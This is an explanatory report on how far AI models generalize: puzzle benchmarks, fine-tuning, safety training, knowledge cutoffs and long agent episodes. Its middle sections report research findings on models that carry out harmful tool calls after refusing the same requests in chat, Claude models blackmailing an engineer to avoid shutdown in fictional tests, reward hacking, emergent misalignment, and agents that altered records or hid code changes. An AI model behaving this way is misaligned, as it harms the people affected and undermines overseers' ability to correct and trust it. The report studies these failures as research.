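Many recent models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89.0%, 57.5% and 0.42% on the same three tests. Models that do well on the older puzzles can therefore still fail at ARC-AGI-3's games. The games also demand exploration and long memory, so unfamiliar rules aren't the only reason for the drop.

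### Generalization or practice

A rise from below 1% to 100% in eight months could mean that models have become much better at learning unfamiliar games. It could also mean that developers trained them on similar games after ARC Prize published the format.

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned the mechanics of each game into logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This looks like real learning, but we would also expect efficient play from a model that had practised a lot on similar games, since it would have less to discover.

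The best evidence that a model was trained on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3 concerns Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed this model after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

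In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from the same genre.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the first game may not test novelty because its mechanics are conventional, and that the second could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower total. Both points are fair, and two games are too few to settle the matter. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Most likely, Opus 5 did get better at unfamiliar games, but by less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests.

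Witness offers little evidence about the near-perfect scores since September, because those came from newer models. Even if those scores reflect generalization, it may extend only to similar games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's own caution that closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world.

A more decisive test would use a game format that no developer has seen, and its designers would run the models before publishing anything about it. If GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessors on this test by as much as it did on ARC-AGI-3, practice on similar games would probably not explain the gain. The designers could also make the rules progressively stranger while keeping the games equally hard for first-time human players. The more scores fell as the rules got stranger, the more they would suggest practice rather than generalization.

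Developers could test this more directly by retraining a model without any puzzle games, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP without drawings. If the retrained model did badly, they could add games back gradually. The fewer games it took to recover the original score, the more of the skill must have come from the rest of the training.

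## Fine-tuning and post-training

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model or put it through post-training, and either step can weaken its robustness. A fine-tuned model may become less accurate on unfamiliar data. A chatbot that refuses harmful requests may stop refusing them once its developers give it tools.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

Full fine-tuning changes every layer of a network, including those that compute its features, while linear probing changes only the final layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ten distribution shifts, starting from CLIP and other pretrained networks.

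| Method | Average on familiar data (%) | Average on shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing under only two of the shifts, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose collection closely followed the methods used for the original datasets. On ImageNet-R, full fine-tuning reached 52.4% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for linear probing.

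Kumar and colleagues explain the difference with a network of two linear layers. A minimal version, with numbers chosen only for illustration, is:

f(x) = v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ define the feature, and v is the final layer. Suppose the correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1. The feature is then perfect, so the network only has to learn v. Suppose also that x₂ is 0 throughout the fine-tuning data, perhaps because it measures something that appears only in sketches.

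Linear probing keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed and learns v = 2, which is right for every input. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together. With very small steps, it stops at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. Their product is 2, so the network is right on all the fine-tuning data. But b₂ is still 1, because its gradient is zero whenever x₂ is zero, so the network multiplies x₂ by 1.25 instead of 2. Linear probing first prevents this, because full fine-tuning then starts from v = 2, where there is no error left to correct, and b₁ doesn't move.

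In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem, weights that fine-tuning did not change preserved what the model had learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning also leaves b₂ unchanged here, but the final layer no longer fits it.

Measurements on real networks support part of this account. On a set of animal photographs, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188, compared with 0.0011 when linear probing came first. The theory also predicts that ordinary fine-tuning moves the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. It did, but the difference was only about 13%, much smaller than in the example.

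The argument holds only if the pretrained features are good. When Kumar and colleagues used an older pretraining method with worse features, full fine-tuning could do better than linear probing even on shifted data. They suggest that good features might come from pretraining data that cover both the familiar and the shifted inputs. Their theorem shows how fine-tuning can lose the benefit of good features, whether they came from such coverage or from something more general.

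### Averaging the weights

Because CLIP works zero-shot, developers can also combine the original model with the fine-tuned one. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged the two models' weights:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

θ₀ is the list of weights in the zero-shot model, θ₁ is the list after fine-tuning, and α is usually 0.5. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either of the originals.

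| CLIP model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 89.0 | 73.4 |
| Fully fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.2 | 79.8 | 68.6 |
| Average of the two, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 76.9 |

Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models recovered the lost robustness and kept the gain on ImageNet. The reason is clearest when fine-tuning changes only the final layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The models make different mistakes, and the zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images, while the fine-tuned model tends to be more confident on ImageNet photographs. Each model therefore has more influence on the average where it is more accurate.

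This explanation doesn't extend to averaging every layer, since a deep network's output isn't linear in its weights. If two networks start from different random weights, averaging them usually gives a network that performs no better than chance. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning stays in a region around the pretrained weights where accuracy remains high along the straight line between the pretrained and fine-tuned models, but they leave open why this happens.

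They also found that a developer could easily overlook the damage from fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned with two different learning rates could be within 0.3 points of each other in accuracy on ImageNet but differ by as much as 8 points on shifted data.

Later work improved on the method and extended it beyond images. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that fine-tuning with masked images gave better accuracy on shifted data than ordinary fine-tuning guided by an averaged model. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged language models from before and after fine-tuning on reasoning problems. The averaged model was more likely to solve a competition mathematics problem at least once in several attempts, and reinforcement learning starting from it reached higher accuracy with less data. These gains came from keeping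 a variety of approaches to a problem, which isn't quite the same as robustness to a new kind of problem.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards good answers that the model produces itself. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared the two on tasks whose written rules or visual appearance changed between training and testing, including navigation from street images. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalised to both kinds of change, but those trained with supervised fine-tuning seemed to have memorised the training rules.

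The models trained with reinforcement learning had first gone through supervised fine-tuning, which the paper reports they needed to give answers in a stable format. The result is therefore about adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning rather than replacing it, although the title suggests two separate, competing methods.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, but examines the training data for the cause and tries to close the gap by filtering the supervised examples. It also cites evidence that smaller models can reason as well as or better than models trained with reinforcement learning when their supervised examples come from a stronger model. This is a good objection to the claim that supervised fine-tuning can only memorise. The two methods usually train on different answers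 and also learn from them differently, so a fair comparison would have to use the same answers for both.

### In distribution for one stage but not another

Because developers train a model in several stages, calling an input "out of distribution" leaves open which stage's data it differs from. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define the term separately for each stage. An input x is out of distribution for stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if:

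p_k(x) < τ_k

where p_k is the probability of x in the stage's data and τ_k is a chosen threshold. Their example is a coding request in an unusual format. Pretraining data may contain plenty of similar code, while the instruction-tuning data contain no request in that format. We should then expect the model to know the code but fail to follow the instruction. If the format is familiar but the request needs a programming library that is missing from the pretraining data, we should expect a well-formed answer with wrong code.

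More examples of instructions might fix the first failure, but the second requires new information, perhaps from the library's documentation. A single accuracy score would not distinguish between the two.

The definition is hard to apply to commercial models. Without access to their training data or an agreed threshold, someone could explain almost any failure afterwards by claiming the input was unusual for some training stage. The definition is more useful when researchers can change one stage and keep the others fixed.

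Robust capabilities are also different from robust intended behaviour. Under new conditions, a model may still be able to do a task but no longer act as its developers meant it to. For example, a model whose safety training consisted of chats may be able to use a bank's payment tools but no longer refuse to misuse them. Losing only the intended behaviour is worse than losing both, because a model that can't use the tools can't do much harm with them.

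### Refusing in chat but not in action

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals in chat carry over to tool use. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions: a plain chat message, a request to a model with tools, and a similar request with added pressure to comply. The tools could, for example, start a wire transfer or change a student's grade. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as those without the required approval.

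Their main measure counts only the requests that a model refused in chat:

divergence = (requests refused in chat but carried out unsafely with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

Without added pressure, divergence ranged from 9.8% for Command R 7B to 51.9% for Qwen3-14B, the model with the second-highest refusal rate in chat. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

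A safety reminder in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) reduced divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. The wording also changed between versions, and the tool requests named particular tools, so the presence of tools doesn't explain the whole gap. All five models are fairly small. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found a similar gap in current frontier models controlling robots, though with only one wording for each task and few trials.

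In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model relies on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI would act in such a story. As evidence, they note that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

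### Safety training that carries over

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in similar situations, which should have fixed the problem if missing coverage were its only cause. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
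| None | – | 22 |
| Good behaviour in situations like the tests | 30 | 15 |
| The same, with answers that explain the reasons | 29 | 3 |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The last row is the most surprising, because its examples show the model only advising a person who faces the dilemma, without using tools, yet training on them helped as much as training on 28 times as many tokens of test-like situations. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour. Improving the answers seems to have mattered more than making the situations resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts, which again suggests that the data mattered more than the training method.

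This is evidence that good behaviour can generalise well beyond the situations in the training data, but it comes from a developer testing its own model. A later report on Anthropic's alignment blog describes substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but also failures in other simulated jobs, where agents altered records or hid a code change.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 invented documents in which AIs behave well, trained a second on documents in which AIs behave badly, and left a third unchanged. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without any safety training. The first copy gave the best answers to multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents,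 but all three had about the same average score on tests where they acted as agents.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation. They trained two Qwen models on documents explaining the principles the models should follow, and then on short chats that demonstrated those principles. Harmful actions in agentic tests fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the documents nor the chats alone reduced harmful actions nearly as much. The documents may mostly affect what a model learns from later examples, and OpenAI's models had no later examples of good behaviour. This can't be the full explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents and stories followed only by general chat training.

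A simpler experiment by Li and colleagues shows how documents could have this effect. They trained one copy of a model on documents that attributed a preference for certain cheeses to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed it to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements of preference for those cheeses. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese examples fit both values, so the documents determined which one each copy learned.

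Training directly on agentic tasks can also make models safer, but it can make them less useful. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that training a small Qwen model on 18,749 examples of agents refusing harmful tasks and completing harmless ones raised its safety score from 60.8% to 100% on one test, but only from 49.1% to 64.5% on another. The model also became less useful. In *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found a similar trade-off, but the effects of safety training largely survived when he later trained the same models to be more helpful.

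### Narrow training with broad effects

Safety training can generalise too little, but training on one narrow task can also change behaviour far outside it. Betley and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic or otherwise harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Training on secure code did not cause it, nor did training on insecure code that the prompts described as educational. The second result suggests that the apparent purpose of the code matters as well as the flaws.

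Other researchers have reproduced the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the training on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, scored 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, and found that alignment fell in all four models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage was broad but uneven. The model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would bring out bad answers, so its earlier training seems to influence where the harm appears.

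Standard tests can miss misalignment caused by fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on a mixture of insecure code and examples of helpful and harmless answers. After this training, DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt mentioned coding. This happened more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. The helpful and harmless examples had apparently taught the models to behave well in some contexts without removing what they had learned from the code.

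Emergent misalignment can also arise when nobody selects bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as by making code pass its tests without solving the problem. Models that learned to do this in Anthropic's own coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations.

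Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to replicate this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They left three loopholes in a set of coding tasks. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and told the models not to use them, but all four models learned to use them in most runs. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

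In the second version, the Olmo models' overall misalignment rates were 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rates were 15% to 65%. The larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than a copy trained without the loopholes. The difference was less clear for the smaller model, because its copy had also become slightly more misaligned. When the team combined the documents with the prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but became less misaligned overall. Reward hacking can therefore lead to other bad behaviour outside Anthropic's systems, but it doesn't always.

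These results complicate the claim that reinforcement learning generalises better. What a model learns from rewards can carry over to new situations, but if the reward has a loophole, a tendency to cheat may carry over too.

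## Events after the training data ends

Web data may include drawings, ciphers and puzzle games, but not events that happened after the data were collected. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If a developer publishes that date, researchers can test the model on later material without searching the training data for it.

### Three effects of time

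Time can make a model less accurate in three ways:

- **Missing facts.** Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, asked models who held various government posts in 2019. A model whose training text ended in 2012 could not have read the answers.
- **Changed language.** A model trained before late 2019 had never come across the word "COVID-19", although it may have learned a lot about viruses and epidemics.
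- **Changed relations.** Under concept shift, the same question gets a new correct answer. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a test of eight language models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed with new evidence. The models often gave the outdated answer, because older literature dominated their training data.

As with the medical exams, failures caused by missing facts are only weak evidence about robustness. Relations that change after the data ends are more dangerous than missing facts, because the training data support the old answer and contain no sign that it is out of date.

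### How quickly models go out of date

Lazaridou and colleagues trained two copies of a 287-million-parameter language model on equal amounts of text. One copy's text ended in September 2017, while the other's included text from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on documents from those two years and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual words a higher probability. The outdated copy's perplexity was 6% higher on one news collection, 8% on scientific abstracts and 16% on a larger news collection.

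The gap widened every month, fastest for names and numbers. A model 60% larger had lower perplexity overall but went out of date just as quickly.

The outdated model did poorly on words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok". Its perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document but only 76 the second time, if the first was still in its context, so it could copy a word it had barely seen in training. When Lazaridou and colleagues put news articles from 2009 in the prompt, a model trained on text up to 2008 answered questions about them as well as one trained up to 2009.

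These were small models by current standards. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used 114 monthly snapshots of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a series of 3-billion-parameter models from scratch, with cutoffs about two years apart, and compared each with a model trained on all the months. The table shows their results converted to percentages of extra perplexity.

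| Text | Near the cutoff (%) | Later months (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 4 | 18 |
| News sites | 2 | 11 |
| Wikipedia pages from the web data | 2 | 7 |
| Stack Overflow (programming answers) | 6 | 16 |
| Documentation for PyTorch | 6 | 22 |
| Documentation for NumPy | 1 | 2 |
| Mathematics answers | −3 | −2 |

The size of the decay depends on the subject, so a later date alone doesn't make a text hard for a model. PyTorch, a software library released in 2016, was still changing quickly, while NumPy dates from 1995 and the rules of mathematics stay the same.

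Missing facts don't explain all of the decay either. On Wikipedia passages that had changed between snapshots, perplexity for proper nouns was 8% higher in later months, but it was also 6% higher on passages that hadn't changed. One possible reason is that the earlier models had trained on less text.

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained separate small models on each year's web text. The models did worse as the gap between training and test years grew, and worse on later years than on equally distant earlier ones. Some of this effect may come from changes in how the web text was collected rather than changes in the web itself. Common Crawl, the archive behind these datasets, expanded its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites in the datasets doubled or tripled.

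Performance can also change with date for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. Thomas and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020 and found that it did better on the more recent ones. All of these articles were old by the time OpenAI trained the model.

Even when the cutoff does affect performance, the decline can begin before it. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested models on software libraries whose interfaces (the commands that programmers use) change between versions. Scores on changing interfaces fell by 4.8 points across versions released before a model's cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it, while scores on stable interfaces stayed flat. The paper attributes the decline to how much code used each version by the time of training. A version released a month before the cutoff falls within the training period, but few people have written about it by then. Udandarao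 and colleagues found a similar gradual effect of frequency for image concepts.

### Training on newer text

Developers can update a model through continual pretraining, which resumes pretraining on newer text. Li and colleagues found that training only on each new month's text made a model forget older web pages, so they mixed in older text, a method called replay. When older text made up half of each month's training and the learning rate fell gradually, one continually updated model roughly matched the series of models trained from scratch while using 2.6 times less computing power.

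Replaying older text helped with NumPy and mathematics but hurt with PyTorch, because much of that text predated the library. Updating the models did little to slow their decay after the new cutoff. They had about 17% extra perplexity on months they hadn't yet seen, compared with 18% for the series trained from scratch.

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) continued training six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages collected after the models' training cutoffs. It tested them on questions drawn from daily news, using an F1 score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to each possible answer. The average score rose by 0.043 on questions about events after the original cutoff and by 0.027 on questions about earlier events. The gain on earlier events probably came from older pages, which remain a large part of any new crawl.

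They also tested the models on pages published after the new training data ended. The average gain was 0.028, about two-thirds of the gain on events that the new data could have covered. So a good part of the improvement may have come from something other than learning particular facts. For example, more recent background knowledge could have made the right answers easier to guess, or the extra training could have made the models better at answering questions in general.

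Öncel and colleagues conclude that the models did not suffer catastrophic forgetting, but many individual answers changed in ways the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff, 25.3% of OLMo2-7B's answers changed from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong. Some of these changes must come from guessing, since a model that guesses both times will change many answers without learning or forgetting anything.

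### Coding and mathematics before and after the cutoff

A model that can solve programming problems should be able to do so whether they were published before or after its training cutoff. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found that GPT-4o solved 52.0% of older problems in Java but only 32.8% of newer ones. In Scala, its score fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. These drops could mean that GPT-4o had memorized solutions to the older problems, or that the newer problems were harder. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in web data. This is some evidence that the newer problems were not harder, but those scores were already low and had less room to fall.

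Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, separated the two explanations more carefully. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on problems from two websites, Codeforces and Project Euler, that had published problems for years before and after the models' cutoff in September 2021. For each problem, they recorded the website's difficulty rating and how often the problem appeared on GitHub, a site where people share code. They then fitted a regression of the form:

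pass rate ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) · postCutoff

The variable postCutoff is 0 for problems older than the cutoff and 1 for newer ones, and multiplying by it lets the effects of difficulty and GitHub presence differ before and after the cutoff. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on problems that appeared more often on GitHub, but only if the problems predated the cutoff. The most likely explanation is that the models had trained on solutions to the older problems. If popular problems were just easier, the models should have done better on them after the cutoff too.

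With small sets of competition problems, it is harder to rule out that models score lower on newer problems because those problems are more difficult. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports a 14.4% advantage for Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems from before its cutoff, but only 20% of the problems were newer. All the models tested did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but results for some other contests were mixed or reversed. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) partly addresses this problem for programming. It collects problems during contests, before solutions appear online, and rates each by how skilled a person must be to have a 50% chance of solving it. Researchers can then compare old and new problems with the same rating.

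A drop after the cutoff can also depend on how the questions are worded. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 1,643 questions based on theorems in dated mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. But most models did worse on the newer papers when asked to fill in words blanked out of the abstracts. Rewording a set of programming problems without changing their solutions also removed a clear drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

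The rewording results suggest that much of the original drop occurred because the models recognized familiar text from before the cutoff, and that their ability to solve problems didn't fall there. They don't rule out contamination in the reworded tests. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of an open model, OLMo2-7B, and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the reworded ones. A model could still have learned the relevant mathematics from the paper, and this method would often fail to detect that.

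*InteractBench* (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on interactive programming problems and found no sudden drop in scores at any problem release year. Given Zhang and colleagues' results, this is only weak evidence that contamination had no effect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some publicly available pretrained models can write out complete test items, with answers, that are absent from the prompt. It proposes recalculating scores with every leaked item marked wrong, a cautious estimate because the model might have solved some of those items anyway.

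*MathArena* (2025) tests models on new competitions to avoid leaked problems, and it still found substantial progress in mathematics. As with the puzzle games, domain contamination remains possible, since a new problem in an annual contest may need the same methods as hundreds of older ones.

### Forecasting

Asking a model about events that haven't happened yet is an even stricter way to keep answers out of its training data. Organizers write questions with a fixed closing date, collect a probability from each forecaster, and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) runs a continuing test of this kind called FutureEval.

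Developers of forecasting bots also practise on past events, using snapshots of the information available at the time. This is faster than waiting for outcomes, but it can leak answers. To prevent this, the event must come after the underlying model's training cutoff, and no page in the snapshot may contain later information.

AI forecasters improved a lot in 2026. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions, meaning that the difference was not statistically significant. On September 5, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds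 of entrants. Luck helps decide who wins such a contest, but it less convincingly explains three of the top five places.

Professional forecasters still had a slight lead in a more direct comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

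These results are evidence that models can reason about events absent from their training data. However, the bots read current news, so the tests measure how well a model uses new information rather than how well its training anticipated the future. Many questions also have close precedents, and Telling the Future points out that AI forecasters can work out how often similar events happened in the past far faster than people can. This method works better for elections than for events with no precedent.

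### Models trained only on old text

Old text contains no accounts of later events, so a model trained only on it is useful for testing forecasting methods on past events. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several other models trained only on old text. ChronoGPT, for example, has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on text available by then.

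*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a training data cutoff of 1913. Its developers measured its perplexity, or how poorly it predicts text, on descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Perplexity rose for events after the cutoff, while that of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed fairly flat. This is good evidence that the developers kept most later knowledge out of the training data, which is hard because old texts often survive in later editions with modern notes.

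The test doesn't show how well TypewriterLM handles the modern world, because a rise in surprise could come from unknown events, new words or an unfamiliar style. A better test of general robustness would give the model an explanation of a later invention or scientific theory, written in words that were common in 1913, and then questions that require it to reason from that explanation. If TypewriterLM did as well on these questions as on similar ones about older ideas, its reasoning would have carried over to material that its training text could not have covered.

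### What retrieval can add

A model can also get new facts through retrieval, which means looking up documents while it answers. Wang and colleagues, who defined "out of distribution" separately for each training stage, argue that some questions can't be answered well without outside help of this kind. They define the set of inputs that a model f can handle by adjusting its parameters as:

R_ε(Θ) = {x : some θ′ in Θ gives an expected loss of at most ε on x}

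Wang and colleagues use the term "parameter coverage ceiling" for the limit of what a model can do with acceptable error after any practical adjustment to its parameters. They claim that questions about facts from after training lie beyond this limit, because an adjustment can only add information present in the data used to make it. Unlabeled questions from users, for example, don't contain the answers.

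Taken literally, the definition doesn't support the claim. Some parameter setting would make a model name the winner of last week's election, even if nobody could know in advance which setting to choose. The argument works only if Θ is restricted to settings that developers could find using data that doesn't contain the answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they define Θ loosely and offer a sketch rather than a full proof.

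With that restriction, the claim is correct but modest. A model can't know a fact that it has neither received nor been able to infer. Öncel and colleagues' experiments suggest that retraining on newer text can also supply the fact, so the limit applies to parameters set before the information was available. The claim doesn't cover what the model can infer from what it already knows, which can include useful probabilities for future events, as forecasting shows.

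Wang and colleagues then define the inputs that an agent can handle as those within reach of its parameters plus those within reach of outside resources:

R_agent = R_ε(Θ) ∪ R_external

The agent's set is at least as large as the model's because it is a union that includes the model's set. Wang and colleagues call this result "tautological by design". It does not show how many inputs the outside resources let a system handle. That depends on whether the system recognizes that it needs to search, finds the right document and uses it correctly.

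The evidence on supplying documents to models is encouraging. Lazaridou and colleagues' outdated model answered questions about new articles as well as an updated one did, and Kandpal and colleagues found that giving models a paragraph containing the answer removed their difficulty with rare facts. In both experiments, however, the researchers chose the right text for the model.

Wang and colleagues concede that retrieval can return the wrong documents and that errors can build up over several steps, but they argue that people can inspect a retrieved document and have nothing to check when a model answers from memory. Being able to inspect documents helps only if the system searches for them. A model that has learned an outdated medical recommendation may answer without looking it up, or may follow its training over a newer document that contradicts it. Searching can also return outdated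 information. A search for how to use a rapidly changing software library will return years of advice for older versions, and the system still has to work out which version the user has.

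## Long agentic episodes

A system that looks up documents chooses part of its own input, because what it reads depends on what it searched for. An agent, a model that acts step by step and sees the results, affects its own input throughout a task. If a coding agent breaks a file at step 5, it will still be working with the broken file at step 40.

In most of the tests described so far, researchers had the test data before they ran the model. In a long episode, the later inputs depend on the model's earlier actions, so a different model would face a different input distribution. Developers can't fully cover this distribution in advance, because each round of training changes the model and therefore the situations it gets into.

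### How mistakes change later inputs

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a model to copy an expert's actions, studied this problem well before language-model agents existed. The usual method, behaviour cloning, trains the model on situations that the expert encountered, but in use the model encounters situations that result from its own actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) points out that the method ignores this change in distribution.

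That paper gives an example in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. Its error rate is ε when it receives the correct previous item. In use, it has to rely on its own previous output, and over T items the expected number of mistakes can be:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

If ε is 1% and T is 100, this comes to about 29 mistakes, compared with one if the model were given the correct previous item each time.

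Ross and Bagnell proved a more general result in 2010, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states as:

J(expert) − J(model) ≲ min(H, εH²)

J is the total reward over an episode of H steps, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given situation, and that the model takes a different action with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. It assumes nothing about how the model behaves in other situations.

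If a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step of an H-step episode, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case it never recovers, so it loses the reward for that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 steps in total. When εH is small, the expected loss is about εH²/2, so it grows with the square of the episode's length. With ε = 0.1%, the expected loss is 4.9 steps in a 100-step episode and 368 steps in a 1,000-step episode, about 75 times as much. A model that recovered immediately after each mistake would lose only 0.1 steps in the shorter episode and 1 in the longer one.

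Error doesn't have to grow this fast. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) links the quadratic result to a measure of training error that counts each action as right or wrong. It also reports guarantees that don't depend on episode length for a broad class of problems. The worst case also requires mistakes that the model can't undo, while a coding agent that finds a bug by running its tests may lose only the few minutes it takes to fix it.

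Pretraining on text resembles behaviour cloning. The model learns to continue text that people wrote, but in a long agentic episode, more and more of the text it continues is its own.
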